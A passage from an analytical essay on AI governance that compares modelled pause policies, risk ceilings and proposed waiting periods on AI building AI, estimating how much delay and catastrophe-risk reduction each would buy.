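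Both of this version's guarantees hold as long as safety productivity is at least 69 percent of the scenario's value. At that level, which Gan calls its productivity bound, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the fitted full-speed benchmark. That comparison understates the benefit, because full-speed development would be more dangerous than the benchmark if safety research were less productive. If productivity equals the scenario's value, the risk under the policy is 2 percent.

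Gan doesn't settle whether another policy could keep both promises when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the scenario's value. The gap exists mainly because the minimum-time formula leaves out step hazard. Resuming development at the original speed doubles the final hazard, so the company needs to halve the hazard once more.

The same formulas show how the delay depends on productivity when the ceiling stays the same:

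| Safety productivity, compared with Gan's scenario | Lower limit on the delay under any policy | Shortest delay under learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | None | None |
| 100% | None | 4.5 months |
| 75% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 69% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 22.5 months |
| 25% | 51 months | 62.5 months |

The same ceiling is therefore compatible with either no delay or a five-year delay. To derive a delay from that ceiling, a government needs a lower bound on safety productivity, meaning a level it can be confident productivity will not fall below.

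The policy also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it lost its value as models became stronger, a year of learning would no longer be enough, even at the research productivity assumed in the scenario. People who expect today's alignment methods to fail on superintelligence therefore have reason to reject the delays in the table, even if they accept Gan's estimate of the current pace of research.

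Under the strict version, customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose the whole value of the first two years' services. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because services become far more valuable once the company has its strongest models and much more compute. If the government can rule out productivity below the scenario's value, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers requires only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1 percent of five-year value.

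Both versions satisfy the ceiling, but at the scenario's productivity the looser one leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe and the strict one leaves 2 percent. Choosing between them means deciding whether reducing the risk by six percentage points is worth giving up about 9 percent of five years' services, which is the kind of question that setting a ceiling was supposed to avoid. Gan reports both quantities but does not convert one into the other.

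### Where the productivity figure comes from

Nobody has measured safety productivity, so Gan bases the scenario's inputs on judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The project guesses that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research would have the same effect, then calculates how productive the research would have to be. Gan's companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets safety productivity from the same guess.

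The calculation in effect treats a guess about how much regulation would help as a rate of scientific progress, and the result is sensitive to that guess. If the project had supposed that regulation would reduce the risk to 60 percent, Gan's method with the same ceiling would give a minimum time of 31.5 months instead of 17.2, and no policy could meet both commitments.

The fitted rate is also fast. At the usual share of compute, the hazard falls at a continuous rate of about 103 percent a year, five times the rate in the running example. Amodei's view that researchers can learn a great deal from current models would support a high figure, but Gan points out that it isn't a number a regulator can rely on. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests and whether a new technique reduces this. To use such results here, they would also need to know how the results translate into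 the chance of losing control of a much stronger model.

The ceiling is no better supported. Gan chose 0.0492 a month because a company that slows down only when it reaches that ceiling uses up exactly a year of lead at the fitted productivity. The allowed delay therefore determined the ceiling, although the method was meant to derive the delay from the ceiling. Gan also reran the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The ceiling fell each time, reaching 0.0018 a month at 5 percent, while the productivity needed to keep both promises stayed the same. A limit based on how much danger people should accept would not become 27 times stricter because AI turned out to be safer than expected.

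The AI Futures Project's figure of 1 percent per company per month is also based on what a country could achieve while racing. Setting the limit by what risk is acceptable requires a separate argument, such as Stuart Russell's comparison with asteroids. At the fitted productivity, meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take at least 93 months. To meet it within the 30 months available, safety research would have to be more than three times as productive as Gan assumes.

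Gan's model is still useful to someone who can defend a ceiling, because it turns a vague dispute about whether there is "enough time" into a question about productivity. An optimist who accepts the ceiling and the one-year deadline has to argue that productivity is above 69 percent of the fitted value. If a pessimist can show that it is below 57 percent, then the government must give up one of its promises.

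### The same ceiling with very different total risks

Gan's ceiling limits the risk in each month but doesn't fix the total, which can be high. If the monthly hazard were 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77.2 percent, slightly more than at full speed with no regulation.

The actual risk depends mostly on when the safety research happens. Gan simulates a company that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. It finishes a year late with a 64.5 percent risk of catastrophe. The strict version of learn-then-replay also takes an extra year and stays within the same ceiling, but its risk at the same productivity is 2 percent. Its risk is lower because the company spends the year of delay with a model that is still fairly safe, rather than holding very dangerous ones.

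Slowing down only at the ceiling can increase the risk. At half the fitted productivity, the company needs 25 extra months, and the risk rises from 75 to about 82 percent. At a quarter, it needs 52 extra months, and the risk reaches 95 percent. The risk rises because the company faces the hazard for many more months, even though the hazard is lower in each one. These figures assume that full-speed development stays at 75 percent risk however weak the research is. If weak research also makes full-speed development more dangerous, which seems more natural, the ceiling at half productivity reduces the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent, but it still takes far more time than the lead allows.

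A government mainly worried about total risk could limit cumulative hazard instead. Gan notes that this would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, but the same arithmetic about time would still apply. Such a limit would be closer to the running example, where the 1 percent limit covers the whole risk of launching.

### Why the best pause is none or the whole lead

Gan also asks how long a single pause should be if the only aim is to reduce total risk. If, after the pause, the company resumes the development path it was already following, the best length is either zero or the entire lead.

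Each month of research during the pause removes a fixed share of the danger still ahead, but adds a month of exposure to the existing model. The second month removes less danger than the first because less remains. It also adds less risk, in the same proportion, because the existing model is now safer. So if the first month is worthwhile, every later month is too, and the company should wait until the lead runs out. Otherwise, no month of waiting is worthwhile.

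At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of the usual safety research removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. From month 15.9, an extra month of research adds more hazard than it removes, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development is left to protect. If knowledge loses some of its value as models get stronger, the harm from each extra month falls faster than the benefit, so a pause of intermediate length still can't be best.

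In the running example, the best wait has an intermediate length because people keep dying of other causes at the same rate, no matter how much progress safety researchers make. Gan's model has no such background hazard. Its only danger from waiting comes from AI, and safety research reduces that danger too.

If a government looks only at danger from AI, its lead over the rival therefore determines when the pause ends, rather than the danger itself. If the lead were ten years instead of one, the same reasoning would recommend a ten-year pause. The result also ignores what customers lose and any monthly ceiling, and a government that cared about either might reasonably choose something in between. It also depends on research staying equally productive throughout the pause. Bostrom expects progress to slow after the first few months, which would give a government a reason to stop before the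 lead runs out.

The government could choose when the pause begins as well as when it ends. Under Gan's main assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the very start. Moving the freed research compute into safety at that point cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting until month 9.2 is better only if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. Even then, the later start lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

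### A limit that responds to evidence

In Gan's model, the government has to commit before it knows how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a rule that adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which by scaling it up or by waiting. Nobody can undo the scaling if it turns out badly, while waiting postpones the benefits.

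The company developing the technology may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it captures a large share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, then sets the next cap based on what the scaling and the passage of time have revealed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across what the company might know or want. Roughly, if a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the cap, it must have seen a good reason for caution, and society would want to act on the same reason. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast, and doesn't need to find out what it knows.

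They also prove that, if there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule giving this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, which a government may want to abandon once it learns something new. But the proof assumes that the regulator's values never change, so a new government that cares less about safety might still want to replace the limit.

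Both results still hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. An adaptive rule would clearly help Gan's government. If the first few months of safety research showed that productivity matched the fitted value, the government could end the learning phase after four and a half months. If they showed that productivity was half that, the government would know it had to extend the deadline or relax the ceiling. It would need evidence good enough to tell the two cases apart.

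The theorem doesn't supply a quantity either. Its worst case covers what the company knows and wants, not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator needs a probability that the technology is bad, a value for its benefits and harms at every scale, and a discount rate. It uses these to work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and that path becomes the cap. Someone who cannot assign those numbers, which is the situation the Anti-Catastrophe Principle was meant for, cannot calculate the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the limits to democratic deliberation, though they say the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

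### How long the lead lasts

The length of a pause can depend on how long the leader would stay ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a rival that starts six months behind, races at full speed while the leader pauses, and catches up after 12 months. The rival takes longer than six months because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and methods, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Nobody has measured that share, which Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time. If the rival's initial rate of progress came entirely from its own research, it would catch up in six months, halving the longest pause a country could take on its own without falling behind.

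A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, cuts the global risk from 80 to 29 percent. A risk ceiling for the leader alone reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but when the rival races, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when both countries' models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up. A government that wants to protect the whole world therefore has to predict how the rival will behave before choosing a ceiling.

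A pause by both countries can last longer, because neither loses ground to the other. If both comply, the global risk falls to 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36. A fourth year lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the danger instead continues until both have finished, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. The case for a joint pause of a particular length therefore depends on which assumption is used.

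Even a joint pause becomes harder to maintain as it goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a country that secretly resumed development would progress faster than it could have at the start. After one year of compliance, the rival would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years, 5.7 months. The less time a country has to discover cheating and respond, the more inspection it needs to deter cheating. Eventually the inspection costs more than the country gains from the agreement.

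| Variation on Gan's example | Last month at which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart development after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |

These months are illustrations rather than forecasts. They depend on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of those values. The game also uses much milder risks than the rest of the model. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months and breaks down at 10.4 months. Before 6.1 months, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than resume development if the other side cheated, so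 its threat to resume is not credible.

The underlying mechanism is more reliable than the dates. In every version Gan tried that gave a country any time to respond, the country had less time after two years than at the start. That is a problem for *AI 2040*, which calls for the United States and China to pause at the level of top human experts for five years. Such a pause would need cheap monitoring, quick responses or a limit on the growth of compute. The AI Futures Project recognizes part of the difficulty and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" because chips left unused during an agreement could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A government that wants a pause longer than its lead therefore has to pay for inspection and arms control as well as safety research, and the length it can achieve depends on how much inspection and arms control both countries will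 accept.

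## Simulations of how much delay proposed rules would buy

A rule that covers only American companies takes less inspection to enforce than a joint pause with China, and one such proposal specifies how long the delay would be. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked Congress to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

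This rule specifies the quantity, but we need to work out how long it would postpone dangerous AI before we can compare it with the delay proposed in the argument for slowing down.

### The numbers and the reasons given for them

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

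The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

The passage that proposes 60 to 90 days gives no reason for that range. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) does report a reason for the 14 days. In Amodei's view, even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. That is true, but a three-day wait would also be enough, so this reason doesn't explain why the delay should be 14 days.

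*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is judging the delay by how much ground Anthropic could lose to competitors, and he doesn't estimate how much safer it would make anyone.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a safety-based reason for the length of a delay. It proposes a wait that would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, during which a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing. The wait might have to grow because stronger models have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time. A regulator could set the number from experience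 by finding out how long the tests take. That would be the time needed to check one model, which may be much less than the time researchers need to learn how to make the next one safe.

### How a wait becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Better AI models speed up research, and faster research produces better AI models sooner. To simulate a rule that imposes a waiting period, the project makes the speed of research depend on the best AI model that has finished its wait instead of the newest one. The delay is how much later AI reaches a milestone with the rule than without it.

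Research continues throughout, so a wait usually costs less than its length. Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast as the old one. In a 60-day wait, the company does with the old model what it could have done in 30 days with the new one, so it loses 30 days. If the new model is only 10 percent faster, it loses five and a half. As long as each model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts,

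delay = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

The delay equals the full wait only if research would stop altogether without the new model.

This is also why the AI Futures Project expects a wait to have larger effects when takeoff is fast and each model is a bigger improvement on the last. The project considers this a political advantage because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule, since it will hardly slow anyone down if they are right.

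Estimates differ on how much the newest model speeds up research. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that companies have a strong incentive to give more computing power to researchers who become more productive, and that AI's share falls below half once the added computing power is counted. If so, denying researchers the newest model would delay them less than METR's figure suggests, and limiting their computing power would delay them more.

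### The simulated delays

Lifland used the project's model to estimate delays to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
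|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates differ because they measure delay to different endpoints. Each new model adds another wait, so the delay is longer for later milestones. Later models probably also speed up research more, so each wait for one of them sets progress back further.

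The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. If the AI Futures Project is wrong about how much AI speeds up its own development, both are wrong in the same direction. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could easily be half or double the figure in the table.

The estimates for the longer wait also depend on assumptions that Lifland calls generous. He assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027, which is very soon for an act of Congress, and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day estimates depend on the wait staying in force throughout takeoff, which Anthropic has not promised. If OpenAI reaches a milestone first, a wait that binds only Anthropic may not delay it at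 all.

Postponing pretraining by six weeks produces much less overall delay. Lifland's median estimate is two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and start the postponed run with better ones.

### How this compares with a year or two

Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals, in their current form, would not buy the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September. Their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year, and the 37 days from Anthropic's own wait is about a tenth.

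A longer wait could close the gap. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces only 3.4 times the delay of a 14-day wait, though it is 4.3 times as long. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait beyond 60 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of 174 days, and a two-year delay would require almost a year. If returns keep diminishing, those waits would be too short. The AI Futures Project's tentative best guess was a nine-month wait, which on this rough extrapolation could produce at most about 19 months of delay.

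Häggström reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. He assumes that Claude, Anthropic's model, goes through six more generations before the company can no longer stop it, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. The total delay is then 84 days. He says both assumptions are generous to Anthropic, and the simulation supports him on the second, since the simulated delay is less than half as long. Under the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei asked for in September. Most of that delay disappears if research continues during the wait.

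Amodei can reasonably reply that he never said the waiting period would provide the year by itself. He calls it a "control rod" that keeps automated AI research from accelerating out of control. Another of his principles for legislation would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about this approach than about limits on computing power, and would let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted. Such pauses could add months or years, depending on what that body considered safe enough. The critics are therefore right that the waiting period would provide well under a year, and the plan sets no length for the pauses that might make up the difference.

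Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that another rule would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. From January 2027, companies could spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on capability research. In their example of a company without the cap, the share is 64 percent. Lifland and a co-author (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run.

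Larsen and Dean nevertheless think that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement. Amodei is more hopeful about how productive safety work would be, so all three could agree exactly on the simulated delay and still disagree about whether a year is enough.

### Starting small

Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and sees it as useful practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, which research counts as improving capabilities, and how to stop employees from using the new model by mistake. It is better to discover problems with those definitions during a two-week trial than when much more depends on them.

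A trial may also show whether outsiders can verify a wait. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule that delays internal use and doesn't mention computing power requires auditors to know what a company's chips are doing, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. annawang proposes that developers file a short digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, so that everyone knows when its wait began. Anthropic has already given METR and other outside evaluators employee-like access, so they could try to check the 14 days now.

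The most important argument for starting with a short wait is that someone can lengthen it later. Congress may find it easier to extend a wait that companies already observe than to impose a long one where none exists. But both Anthropic and the proposed rule leave extensions to general discretion, with no stated test for when to make one. If research is accelerating as quickly as METR's findings suggest, the next few models could also arrive before anyone uses that discretion.

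Waiting fourteen days is also weak evidence that a company would wait three months with a rival close behind. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally, and that one option is to give up the project. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer will reject that advice.

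### From months of delay to risk

None of these simulations estimates how much risk a month of delay removes. The running example gives a figure only because its rate of progress is assumed. The table shows the risk that remains after each delay at that rate and at two faster rates from earlier sections: the 70 percent a year that would make Amodei's claim plausible, and the 103 percent that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

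| Delay | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 70% a year | Risk falls 103% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 37 days | 19.6% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| 126 days | 18.7% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| 1 year | 16.4% | 9.9% | 7.1% |
| 2 years | 13.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The 126 days of delay from a 60-day wait would therefore cut the risk of extinction by 1.3 to 6 percentage points. Even the lower figure could justify the rule, since a one-point cut is very valuable on most of the accounts in earlier sections. But neither figure is the great reduction Amodei described. The risk would have to fall at about 400 percent a year to go from 20 to 5 percent in 126 days.

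Delay is also a poor measure of rules that make AI safer in other ways. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research. This delays no capability, but the company's risk of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from a lower starting point of 25 percent to 14. Those figures depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, but a simulation that reported only delay would show no benefit from the policy. It would also leave out the more than 100 Anthropic employees now moving to safety and security work, and the 18,000 security flaws that the company says it has found and fixed.

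What a company does during a wait also matters. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company's monitoring is too weak for public release, it is certainly too weak for letting the model design the next one. A simulation could give the same delay whether the model was in public use or sat idle for those 90 days, but only public use might expose faults that the company's own tests had missed.

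The same number of months may be more useful at one stage of takeoff than at another. The AI Futures Project prefers extra time late, when the danger is greater and stronger AIs can help with alignment, but Gan's 12-month pause works best at the very start. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would add about two months before AI research is fully automated, and another one and a half to three months between then and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Whether the earlier or later months reduce risk more depends on how much of today's alignment research will still work on much stronger models.
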